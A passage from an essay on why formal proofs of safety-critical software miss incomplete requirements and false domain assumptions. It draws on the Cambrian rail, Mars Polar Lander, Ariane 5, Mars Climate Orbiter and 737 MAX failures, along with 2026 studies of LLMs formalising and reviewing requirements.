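Network Rail, the line's owner, had hired experienced contractors and set up expert review groups, but it had not asked those groups or the assessor to examine the GEST requirements critically. After the incident, it first relied on procedure again. Staff retyped every restriction after a restart, and a test train confirmed them. RAIB recommended a technical solution, and Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator, recorded that recommendation as closed more than six years after the incident.

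### A correct formula and an incomplete model

The requirement that failed in Wales is easy to state: a restriction, once set, is enforced until someone cancels it. In LTL it becomes

always (set → (enforced unless cancelled))

"Set" means the radio block centre has just stored the restriction, "enforced" means the restriction is in the centre's memory and so is sent to trains, and "cancelled" means a signaller has removed it. The formula uses "unless" rather than the stricter "until" because a restriction may never end.

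Suppose an engineer or an LLM models the radio block centre with one memory cell and three events. Setting a restriction fills the cell, cancelling it empties the cell, and sending a permission to a train leaves the cell unchanged. The proof that a restriction stays in force until someone cancels it relies on the fact that only cancelling can empty the cell. The formula is right and the proof is valid, but the model doesn't include a restart.

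If the engineer adds a restart that empties the cell, the prover returns a counterexample with two events: set, restart. The natural response is the one Ansaldo's designers chose, which is to hold all trains after a restart until GEST has resent the restrictions and a signaller has checked them. The formula then has to allow for the minutes when no train has permission to move:

always (set → ((permitted → enforced) unless cancelled))

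If the model assumes that resending always works, the prover accepts this formula too. The formula fails again only if the model lets the Operation thread stop. The counterexample is then the sequence of events that occurred in Wales. A signaller sets a restriction, the thread stops, the radio block centre restarts, and a signaller sees green flags and lets the trains go.

Ansaldo's designers had accounted for restarts, which happened almost monthly, but they had overlooked a failure that could come before a restart and disable both the resending and the check. Every safeguard for a rare event can itself fail, so adding the obvious unusual events to the model isn't enough.

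After an accident, an event missing from the model is easy to confuse with a missing requirement. Once someone adds the missing event, the prover finds the counterexample without further help. But if a requirement is missing, adding events does not help, because there is no formula for them to violate. If the engineers had written formulas only about how signallers enter and remove restrictions, a prover would have verified the system however many restarts and stopped threads the model included.

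The Cambrian project had both gaps, since nobody analysed what would happen if a thread stopped and nobody required separate routes for the data. Attempting a proof could have compensated for the missing requirement about routes. The enforcement formula fails even if nobody has thought about routes, and the counterexample would have led the engineers to the shared thread. This is a good reason to write broad requirements about outcomes, such as the enforcement rule, before detailed ones about mechanisms.

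It also suggests an easy way to find missing events, which is to let every thread in the model stop at any moment. RAIB describes three relevant threads in the GEST server, so this would have added three events without anyone having to imagine a corrupted database. However, the prover would also produce counterexamples that engineers consider too unlikely to matter. Each one they rule out becomes a domain assumption, which may be false but is at least written down.

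### New requirements after launch

Lutz and Ines Mikulski, a colleague at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied what engineers change when a gap survives until a system is in use. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examined 189 highly critical reports of unexpected behaviour from seven spacecraft after launch. Most led to changes in procedures, documents or software on the ground. The other 44 concerned the software on board:

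| Response | Reports |
|---|---|
| Correction to the code only | 15 |
| New requirement | 11 |
| Correction to the design logic | 9 |
| Repair of an earlier faulty patch | 2 |
| Existing emergency command sent | 1 |
| Correction abandoned because of cost and schedule | 1 |
| Not classified | 5 |

In the reports that could be classified, all 11 changes to requirements were additions rather than corrections of wrong requirements. Seven dealt with rare events. In one, both units of a redundant pair failed, which made a message queue overflow and the computer restart. In another, a cloud of debris temporarily prevented a spacecraft from determining its position. The other four compensated for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that could not deploy as planned.

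Missing requirements were much more common than wrong ones but accounted for only a quarter of the software changes, while code and design logic accounted for more than half. It is also debatable whether anyone should have written all 11 before launch. Lutz and Mikulski described the missing requirements as hard ones that involved subtle or unexpected circumstances, and had difficulty seeing how better requirements work could readily have prevented the changes. They still recommended thorough hazard analysis and contingency planning.

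The study probably also undercounts the worst errors, because a spacecraft has to survive an error to receive new software. NASA lost two of the seven spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, and could not update their software after the errors that destroyed them.

Testing also found many missing requirements. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski analysed 326 reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers. Of the 160 that led to changes in the flight software, 35 (22%) involved a missing requirement, close to the 25% in flight. They analysed a larger set of test reports in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), where the figure was 46 of 218 (21%). Many of these requirements concerned timing or startup. For example, one component had to wait for a motor to finish its initial movement, and the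 software had to re-enable a reset driver during a reboot.

These tests could expose gaps in the requirements because testers reported anything that surprised them, even when the software met its specification. One tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected it to reject them. Instead, the unit carried them out when it rebooted. This was the specified behaviour, so a prover would have accepted it, but an operator who made the same assumption in flight could have caused a serious problem. A project that replaces system tests with proofs no longer has people comparing the running system with expectations that nobody wrote down.

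Lutz and Mikulski also found ten cases, three in testing and seven in flight, in which projects met a newly discovered requirement by changing a procedure. They advised putting such requirements into software instead when errors would be severe, because people do not always follow procedures. In Wales, the signallers apparently followed their procedure, but it relied on a screen that the same fault had frozen.

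### Language models as translators and critics

An LLM that translates requirements into formulas will usually inherit their gaps. One of the GEST software requirements asked for a constant display of the current restrictions, "refreshing periodically as new RBC messages are received and processed" (RBC stands for radio block centre). A model could reasonably translate the quoted part as

always (processed → next (shown = received))

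This means that whenever the server processes a message, the screen then shows what the message contained. Once the Operation thread stops, the server processes no more messages, so a frozen screen satisfies the formula. The word "constantly" in the same requirement would justify something stronger, such as always (shown = stored), but no real screen could satisfy that because messages take time to arrive. Someone would have to relax it, and could easily end up with the weaker formula again.

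A model can also miss requirements that people find in the same text, which is a different error from dropping a phrase while formalising a single requirement. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview on informal descriptions of three systems in which robots work with people or goods. The model first had to extract the requirements, and it missed 28 of the 71 (39%) that the researchers had written by hand. It usually captured the normal sequence of tasks but often omitted conditions that prevent endless loops, guarantees that a task will finish, and ways of detecting failures. For one system it also missed the robot's battery charge and the person's fatigue. The figures are approximate because an LLM matched the model's requirements to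 the handwritten ones and the researchers acknowledged that the test needed more repetitions.

The model produced 55 requirements, ten of which matched nothing on the researchers' list. Some were plausible rules that the description did not mention, such as a safe following distance. Tagliaferro and colleagues treated these as errors, which is fair if the model's task is only to translate the description. But if the engineers had forgotten about following distance, that rule might be the most valuable line in the output. Only someone who knows the system can tell whether an added rule is useful.

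A critic's job is to look for such gaps, and the evidence on how well LLMs do this is mixed. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested ten Claude and GPT models on 13 requirements for a robotic mechanism on the International Space Station. Three evaluators had agreed on the flaws in each requirement. Across 100 runs, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, found a median of 33% of the flaws and raised false alarms in 11% of the places where there was no flaw. GPT-5, from August 2025, found 47%, with 24% false alarms. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, found only 30%.

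In its median run, Opus 4.7 missed half of the incomplete requirements and wrongly flagged 9% of the complete ones. These percentages imply that only two of the 13 requirements were incomplete, so they are weak evidence of how well the model detects incompleteness. Shefa and colleagues counted a requirement as complete if it included all the necessary conditions and details. They did not check whether any requirement was missing from the set.

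Parveen, Akbari and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question in *Ask the Peers*. They removed requirements in certain categories, such as security, performance or fault tolerance, from existing sets of requirements in four collections. In some trials they removed a whole category, and in others they left it with fewer requirements than is typical for similar projects. GPT-5.1 then ranked 11 categories by how likely each was to have a gap. The score is the chance that a category with a gap ranks above one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

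| Method | Category removed | Category thinned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with the requirements text only | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 with statistics from similar projects as well | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Comparison of counts, without an LLM | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The last method compares the number of requirements in each category with the average for similar projects. Parveen and colleagues acknowledge that it had an advantage, because they created the gaps by reducing those numbers. It would not detect a condition missing from a requirement, since the count would stay the same. Comparing the two GPT-5.1 rows is more informative. From the text alone, the model had some ability to detect a missing subject, but none to detect unusually thin coverage of a subject.

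The GEST documents look more like the thinned case. They contained several requirements about displaying restrictions correctly and one about resynchronising the data, but none about separate routes. Finding that omission is a different task from ranking categories, so the scores may not carry over. Still, comparing similar projects could have helped in the Welsh case. The French line was similar, and a comparison with its final design would have shown that only one of the two lines kept its temporary restrictions through a restart.

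Omissions may be harder for models to find than other errors. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys, which are lists of acceptable answers, and had models review them. The models detected wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions. After the researchers subtracted false alarms on correct keys, the ratio fell to about three, and detection of omissions was not clearly above zero. They explain that a reviewer can see an extra answer on the page but has to think of a missing one. The study tested answer keys rather than requirements, and most of the models were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so the exact ratios may not apply to stronger systems reviewing requirements.

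When the prompt contained the rule that defined a list, the same models could write the rule as a program almost without error, even though they made many mistakes when they listed the members themselves. This suggests that engineers would handle unusual conditions better by giving an LLM a general rule to write into the formal model, such as "any thread may stop at any moment", than by asking it for everything that could go wrong. The prover would then work through the combinations. None of these experiments tried this on a control system.

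For now, an LLM that translates requirements into a formal specification seems likely to carry over omissions and sometimes to add more. An LLM that reviews the requirements should catch some omissions, particularly if it can compare similar projects, but nobody should treat a review that finds none as evidence that the document is complete. The best models of late 2026 may do better than the older ones used in these experiments.

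### Models that have read the accident reports

If an LLM were given the original GEST requirements and added one for separate data routes, this would now prove little, because it might be reproducing the answer from its training data. RAIB published its report in December 2019, with the wording of the key requirements and an explanation of what they lacked. If a model has been trained on public web pages since then, its training data quite possibly includes the report and almost certainly includes accounts of Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX.

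Researchers could disguise the case by turning the speed restrictions into dose limits for hospital pumps, renaming everything and moving the shared fault to a different part of the software. If a model found the gap in the original but not in the disguised version, it was probably relying heavily on memory of the original. Researchers could also use failures that became public after the model's training ended, but there are few of these, and investigations are slow (RAIB's took 26 months).

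Parveen and colleagues removed requirements from research collections, at least some of them public, so GPT-5.1 may have already seen the missing requirements. That would tend to raise its scores, which makes its failure on thinned categories more convincing and its partial success on absent ones less so. A cleaner test would remove requirements from unpublished documents.

Outside a test, it is an advantage for an LLM to remember old accidents. RAIB found that the rail industry had no formal process for passing lessons about software failures from one engineering discipline to another. Lutz and Mikulski described four misunderstandings during flight that the projects did not correct, although each report noted that the same thing could happen on future spacecraft. An LLM that reminded the next team of such cases could prevent some repeats, even if it were no better than people at foreseeing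 new failures.

But the model would have to apply what it learned in training to a document that does not mention the earlier accident. Gemini 3.1 Pro preview's training data presumably included a great deal about failure detection, and its instructions in Tagliaferro's experiment were to focus on safety, among other things. It still often left failure detection out.

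## False assumptions about equipment and interfaces

A specification can cover every situation and still fail because it relies on a false assumption, such as one about a sensor, another program or a rocket's flight path. The assumption may have been wrong from the start, or may have been right for an earlier machine and become wrong when engineers reused the design. The software then meets its specification but the requirement fails, as with the sliding train.

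Reviewers rarely find these errors by reading the specification, because a false belief can be consistent with everything else in the document. Tests often miss them too, since engineers build simulators from what they believe about the equipment. If they think a sensor switches on only at touchdown, their simulated sensor will do the same. To find the error, someone has to compare the document with the real device or talk to people who have worked with it. Lutz's finding that interface faults came mostly from poor communication between teams suggests that this often doesn't happen.

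### Mars Polar Lander

Lockheed Martin built Mars Polar Lander, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission for NASA. The lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. It sent no data during its descent, so the cause is not certain. But JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) found little doubt that the probable cause was software shutting down the descent engines too early.

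Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two "touchdown" readings in a row as a landing. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still on its parachute. In tests, this movement usually made the sensors give a false signal, which lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two readings in a row, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes did.

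Under the system requirements, the software was to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload constant. A further sentence prohibited "use" of the readings until the lander had come down to 12 metres (engineers later changed this to 40 metres). According to JPL, that sentence was meant to protect against failed sensors and false signals, but it mentioned neither. Engineers left it out when they transferred the rest of the touchdown requirements to the software requirements document.

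The programmers therefore worked from four requirements. The software had to read the sensors 100 times a second, and it had to be able to check for touchdown whether or not engine shutdown was enabled. On enabling shutdown, it had to mark as bad any sensor that showed touchdown twice in a row. Finally, it had to treat two such readings from any good sensor as a landing. The program they wrote appears to meet all four, and this is what it probably did on Mars:

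1. The legs unfolded, and a sensor gave two false readings in a row. The program set a variable, the touchdown indicator, to "true".
2. The false signal ended and the sensor read correctly again. The indicator stayed "true" because no line of code reset it.
3. About a minute later, the radar detected a height of 40 metres. The program checked the sensor, found it healthy and enabled shutdown.
4. The indicator was "true", the sensor was good and shutdown was enabled, so the program stopped the engines. The lander fell and hit the ground at 20 to 22 metres per second.

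For the next lander, engineers corrected the fault with one line of code that resets the indicator at every reading.

Some people on the project had seen the false signals, which appeared in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997. The reviewers who went through the touchdown code two weeks later did not consider them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the software reviews. JPL describes the signals as understood but says the software designers and systems engineers were unaware of them, so the knowledge presumably stayed with the people who built and tested the legs. A systems engineer who did hear of the signals might have thought the 40-metre rule had dealt with them.

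The tests missed the fault. Programmers tested each unit of the software against its written requirements, which no longer included the safeguard. They did try a sensor that was stuck on, and the program correctly ignored it, which increased their confidence. In June 1998 engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, a test that could have revealed the problem. But an error in a drawing had led to incorrect wiring, so the software received no signal from the sensors. The engineers corrected the wiring and checked it by pushing on the footpads, but did not unfold the legs again.

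After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, JPL had more than 50 senior specialists work out how the upcoming landing could fail. Their list included a premature touchdown signal, but Lockheed Martin's account of the software's design and testing satisfied them. The fault showed up in a test of the next lander, when an engineer pressed a touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised that the engines shut down prematurely.

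### Proving the touchdown rule

A proof that the program met its software requirements would probably have succeeded. Even with the lost sentence restored, a proof could have succeeded, because "use" of the data is ambiguous. An engineer or an LLM might translate it as

always (stop → enabled)

where "stop" means the program commands the engines to stop, and "enabled" means the radar has detected a height of 40 metres. The faulty program satisfies this formula, since it waits for the radar before acting on the old indicator. A better formula is

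always (stop → (enabled and touching))

where "touching" means that the two latest readings from one good sensor both show touchdown. If "touching" refers to the readings themselves, the proof fails and exposes the fault. But the program already has a variable that is supposed to mean the same thing, the touchdown indicator. If the author of the formula uses that variable, the proof succeeds, because the indicator is "true" when the engines stop.

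The result also depends on the model of the sensor. If the model allows any sequence of readings, the prover will find the fatal one (on, on, off, then the radar's detection of 40 metres), even if nobody knows how the legs behave. If the model assumes that a sensor either works or is stuck on, that sequence cannot occur in it, and the proof succeeds even with the better formula. The lander's engineers had tested only a sensor stuck on, so a model based on their tests would have had this gap.

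It is therefore safer to start by assuming that the sensor can give any reading at any time. But the engineers then can't prove the requirement they really care about, that the engines run until a leg is on the ground, because two false readings below 40 metres would stop the engines early. To complete the proof, they must add the assumption that the sensors give no false signals below 40 metres, which someone who knows how the legs behave could then read and object to.

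### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds after lift-off. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused the unit and its software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. The rocket carried two of these units, one as a backup.

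Part of the unit's software aligns it before launch by finding the direction of gravity and of north. The calculation is meaningless once the rocket is moving. On Ariane 4 it still ran for about 40 seconds of flight, so that the launch team could restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

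One result of the calculation, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted the bias from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can be very large, to a 16-bit integer, which can only be between −32,768 and 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. In a made-up example where the bias reached 10,000 on Ariane 4 and grew in proportion to speed, it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5, which is too large for a 16-bit integer.

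When the conversion failed, the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which had the same software and measured the same motion, shut down about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The computer treated it as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The specification required the units to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that errors would come from random hardware faults, which a backup unit is unlikely to share. Both units shut down as required, so a proof would not have revealed a problem with the shutdown.

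The engineers had also identified seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because the computer had to stay below 80% of its capacity and they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners then agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

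That decision affected the tests. The supplier tested the real unit thoroughly, but without the Ariane 5 trajectory, which was not in the unit's specification. Engineers at another site simulated whole Ariane 5 flights, but with software models in place of the real units. They had planned to use the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that testing the real unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the problem.

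### Specification error or programming error

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors" in the unit's software, and engineers have since argued about which kind mattered more. One could reasonably call the failure a programming error, because the programmers protected similar conversions in the same part of the code but not this one. Since the alignment result had no use after lift-off, capping it at 32,767 would probably have saved the rocket.

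Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) disagreed in *Design by Contract*. The programmers' analysis had correctly ruled out an overflow on Ariane 4, and no program can check for every impossible event. They called the failure a "reuse specification error" because engineers had reused a module with no stated limits. Their remedy was a contract with a precondition that the horizontal bias must not exceed a maximum. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because any competent reviewers would have checked each use of the routine against its precondition.

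*Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) questioned each step of this argument. Programmers who considered an overflow impossible might never have written the precondition, or might have written it incorrectly, as Jézéquel and Meyer had done in their own example. Their example took an integer as input, although the failure occurred during the conversion to an integer, and it set no lower limit, although a large negative number would also have overflowed. Reviewers at the supplier could not have compared the limit with a trajectory they did not have. Garlington thought a full system test was a more reliable remedy. Jézéquel replied that his and Meyer's article had been much less ambitious than Garlington supposed.

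Garlington seems right that a contract read only by people might not have saved the rocket. A prover would have made the contract more useful, because someone would have had to supply an upper limit on the horizontal bias for it to complete the proof. With a limit derived from the Ariane 5 trajectory, the proof fails and reveals the problem, but with the Ariane 4 limit, it succeeds and the rocket still breaks up. "False domain assumption" therefore describes this failure better than either side's label, although better code or a better contract might have prevented it.

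LLMs could remove one of Garlington's doubts. The rule that a number must fit into 16 bits follows from the code alone, so a model could easily write that precondition for every conversion, including those the programmers thought could not overflow. But the code doesn't contain the Ariane 5 trajectory. A model that also received the old Ariane 4 documents might well copy the "large safety margin" into the new specification as a fact.

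Reused software can also contain functions that are no longer needed. Leveson describes a Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999. Its software filtered roll measurements. The satellite's manufacturer had found the filter unnecessary, but the project kept it for consistency. An engineer entered a wrong constant for the filter, which reduced the measured roll rate to zero. An LLM that drafts a specification from existing code would probably include such a filter, since the code would not show that it was unnecessary.

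### Mars Climate Orbiter

In the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, the interface document was correct, but the software did not follow it. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft approached Mars in September 1999 at an estimated height of 57 kilometres instead of the planned 226. The lowest survivable height was about 80 kilometres.

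During the flight, the orbiter regularly fired small thrusters to slow its reaction wheels, which spin to control its orientation. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. According to NASA (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers had used the interface specification properly, and investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing.

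Formal proof should catch an error like the Mars Climate Orbiter's, because the code contradicted a correct specification. But a formal version of the interface document could easily have lost the units. Suppose the contract requires the number in the file to equal the thruster's force multiplied by the firing time. A program that takes the force in pounds from a data table and multiplies it by the time satisfies that contract. The proof fails only if the formal language tracks units or the contract includes the factor of 4.45 that converts pounds to newtons, and the contract's author would have to know that the table is in pounds to include it. Someone must also decide that ground software is worth proving, and NASA found that the project's checks had not adequately covered it.

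False beliefs about the spacecraft made the error harder to notice. The navigators assumed that the orbiter was much like an earlier one, Mars Global Surveyor. But the new orbiter's solar array was asymmetrical, so sunlight turned the spacecraft more strongly and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. For a long time, the navigators also did not know that the orbiter calculated the velocity changes in the correct units and transmitted them to Earth. Comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

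| Loss | Proof against the specification the programmers had | What a proof would have needed to expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | Probably succeeds | A formula about the latest sensor readings, and a sensor model that allows brief false signals |
| Ariane 5 | Succeeds with the Ariane 4 limit on horizontal bias | A precondition on the conversion, and the Ariane 5 trajectory |
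| Mars Climate Orbiter | Fails if the formal version includes units | Units in the formal specification, and a decision to verify ground software |

### Language models and interface tables

LLMs that draft specifications can't get such assumptions right until they solve the simpler problem of identifying which signal a requirement refers to. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, tested this on control software that points a satellite at the Sun when its orientation is unknown or abnormal. A panel of experts wrote LTL formulas for 76 of the 79 requirements in the 38-page requirements document and judged the other three too general to formalise.

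One requirement for related satellite software says that the satellite should leave a certain mode once its rotation has stayed below 0.15 degrees per second on all axes for 44.8 seconds. An engineer can learn from the interface table, which lists the software's signals, that a variable called dwCount tracks this. An LLM given only the sentence lacks this information. In Ma and colleagues' example, the model split the phrase about rotation into several propositions that corresponded to nothing in the software. They also found that models often left out the current mode as a condition, or the "next" operator needed for a change that takes effect in the following control cycle.

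Their system, AeroReq2LTL, adds a data dictionary and a set of sentence templates. One of the 79 requirements concerns a satellite that navigates by inertial sensors. If the signal from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds, the computer must immediately switch to the star tracker, which finds the satellite's orientation from the stars. AeroReq2LTL processes the requirement as follows:

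1. **Extraction.** A program takes the requirement's paragraph and the related interface table from the document. The table lists flagBD (whether the BeiDou signal is available), deTCount (a timer) and flagSTS (the status of the star tracker).
2. **Dictionary.** The system replaces phrases with conditions on these variables. "BeiDou signal is unavailable" becomes flagBD = FALSE, and "exceeding 12.8s" becomes deTCount > 12.8.
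3. **Template.** An LLM rewrites the requirement in a fixed pattern with places for the mode, the condition, the timing and the action.
4. **Formula.** Fixed rules, without an LLM, convert the result to LTL.

The formula is

always ((subMode = INM and flagBD = FALSE and deTCount > 12.8) → flagSTS = TRUE)

where INM stands for inertial navigation mode. Ma and colleagues contrast it with the kind of formula that an earlier tool, NL2SPEC, produces: always ((a and b) → eventually c). That version has no 12.8-second threshold and lets the computer delay the switch indefinitely.

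They compared AeroReq2LTL with NL2SPEC, with another earlier tool called NL2LTL, and with a plain request to the model. They also removed the dictionary and the templates in turn. The results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, were:

| Method | Correct formulas | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 27 | 35% | 36% |
| NL2LTL | 37 | 49% | 49% |
| NL2SPEC | 46 | 61% | 61% |
| AeroReq2LTL without templates | 41 | 52% | 54% |
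| AeroReq2LTL without dictionary | 53 | 69% | 70% |
| AeroReq2LTL | 67 | 85% | 88% |

Precision is the share of generated formulas that were correct, and recall is the share of the 76 formalisable requirements that received a correct formula. AeroReq2LTL produced nine incorrect formulas, and three formulas for the requirements that should have had none. It did a little worse with DeepSeek-V3 (64 correct) and GPT-3.5 (59), which are also from 2024 or earlier.

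Removing the templates hurt performance more than removing the dictionary, so much of the improvement came from getting the temporal logic right. Without the dictionary, the model sometimes chose a plausible but wrong variable, such as flagSPS instead of flagSP. The other methods worked from the requirement text without the interface tables, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in information. A model from late 2026 could take in the whole document at once and might do much better than these baselines, but the study did not test one.

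Experts supplied part of the mapping. Ma and colleagues built the first version of the dictionary from eight earlier software packages, and aerospace engineers reviewed and corrected it. Experts also helped translate complicated conditions, such as the one about slow rotation, into variables. The 88% therefore reflects this earlier human work as well as the LLM, even though the final run needed no manual intervention.

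A mistake in the dictionary would spread to every formula that uses the entry. The paper itself shows how easily such a mistake could occur. Its text gives the slow-rotation condition as dwCount > 44.8 seconds, but an illustration of the dictionary has dwCount ≤ 44.8 seconds. The second version is true as soon as the counter starts, so it would let the satellite leave the mode while still tumbling. Confusing units could also let it leave too early. The software runs in 128-millisecond cycles, so 44.8 seconds is 350 cycles. If dwCount counted cycles instead of seconds, a threshold of 44.8 would allow the change after 45 cycles, or less than six seconds.

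### When the documents share the false belief

Ma and colleagues describe the interface tables as "ground truth". The tables may be reliable about the names and types of variables, but they can be wrong about how a variable relates to the equipment. If the software failed to reset dwCount when the satellite started to rotate faster, the formula would allow a mode change after a total of 44.8 seconds of slow rotation, even if those seconds were not consecutive. Mars Polar Lander had essentially the same fault, since its touchdown indicator stayed "true" after the signal had ended.

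An LLM with a similar table for the lander would probably have linked "touchdown" to the touchdown indicator, and the faulty program would have passed the proof. Linking phrases to program variables lets existing tools use the formula, but the formula then depends on the program to keep those variables accurate. For important conditions, it would be safer to define the proposition in terms of raw sensor readings and require a separate proof that the program's variable agrees with them.

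The 88% does not measure this risk. The experts wrote their reference formulas for the same requirements document, so if the document's interface table were wrong about a sensor, the system's formula could match the reference and be counted as correct. A verification tool later confirmed 63 of the 67 correct formulas, but it compared them with recorded runs of the software rather than with a satellite in orbit.

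Building the dictionary from older projects also carries a risk like the one in Ariane 5. AeroReq2LTL reduces this risk by giving priority to the new project's documents when a term refers to different variables in the old and new software. This works only when the new documents conflict with the old entry. If a variable keeps its name but the new satellite turns faster or has a noisier sensor, the old entry will still look correct. Similarly, the Ariane 5 requirements for the guidance unit included no trajectory that could have contradicted the old assumption.

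Giving an LLM more documents should help when they disagree or when one contains the missing fact. For Mars Polar Lander, the system and software requirements differed by one crucial sentence, and the results of the 1997 leg test showed the false signals. An LLM given all of this would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem, especially if someone had asked it to compare the documents. For Ariane 5, the LLM would have needed the trajectory from elsewhere in the project, because the unit's specification was consistent with the mistake. Engineers who use LLMs to draft specifications should therefore provide requirements, interface tables, test reports and documents about neighbouring equipment. This could be a lot of material, since Ma and colleagues note that a complete aerospace system often has more than 1,000 requirements.

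If every document contains the same false belief, someone has to examine the equipment. An LLM could still help by writing down what each proposition assumes and suggesting a test that could prove the assumption wrong. For the lander, the assumption would be that two "touchdown" readings mean a leg is on the ground, and an obvious test is to unfold the legs and watch the sensors. Engineers would then have to run the test, and repeat it if they found the sensors miswired, as happened in June 1998.

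## Misjudged users and hazards

A specification can describe the equipment correctly and still depend on a wrong judgement about people. Its writers may assume that a pilot will react within a few seconds, that a clinician will enter data in the expected way, or that someone will notice a fault. They also rate how serious each failure would be, which in aviation determines how much protection a system needs. If they expect a person to deal with a failure, they will rate it as less serious and ask for fewer safeguards.

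### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. All 346 people on board died. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly.

The MAX's new engines tended to raise the nose further when the aircraft already met the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on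 the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one could activate MCAS. On the Lion Air flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight the difference reached 59 degrees. Software that compared the two readings would have detected the fault.

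Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated this hazard "major" in normal flight, which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to the Indonesian accident report, which AirInsight quotes, the rating meant that Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously. The rating relied on assumptions about pilots that Boeing used for all its models and that were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator:

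- Pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately adjust the stabilizer to remove the extra force on the control column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing rated the same failure "hazardous" in less usual flight conditions, which required a probability of no more than one in ten million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had counted the one-in-a-thousand chance of the aircraft being in those conditions towards this target, so the system itself could fail with a probability of one in ten thousand and still meet it. The reviewers thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing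 flight tests, not for this calculation.

### Four seconds

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before they respond to a simulated malfunction, often one second for recognition and three for reaction. Manufacturers seem to have turned this delay into a design assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily.

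Boeing also changed how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation. The limit was originally 0.6 degrees, and Boeing raised it to 2.5 when it extended MCAS to lower speeds. The Indonesian report, as quoted in the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that this allowed a much greater movement than the original safety assessment had specified. Some arithmetic shows why the change matters, if the rate was the same throughout:

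| Event | Time after activation | Stabilizer movement |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS reaches the original limit | 2.2 seconds | 0.6 degrees |
| Pilot responds as assumed | 4 seconds | 1.1 degrees |
| Pilot responds after twice as long | 8 seconds | 2.2 degrees |
| MCAS reaches the raised limit | 9.3 seconds | 2.5 degrees |

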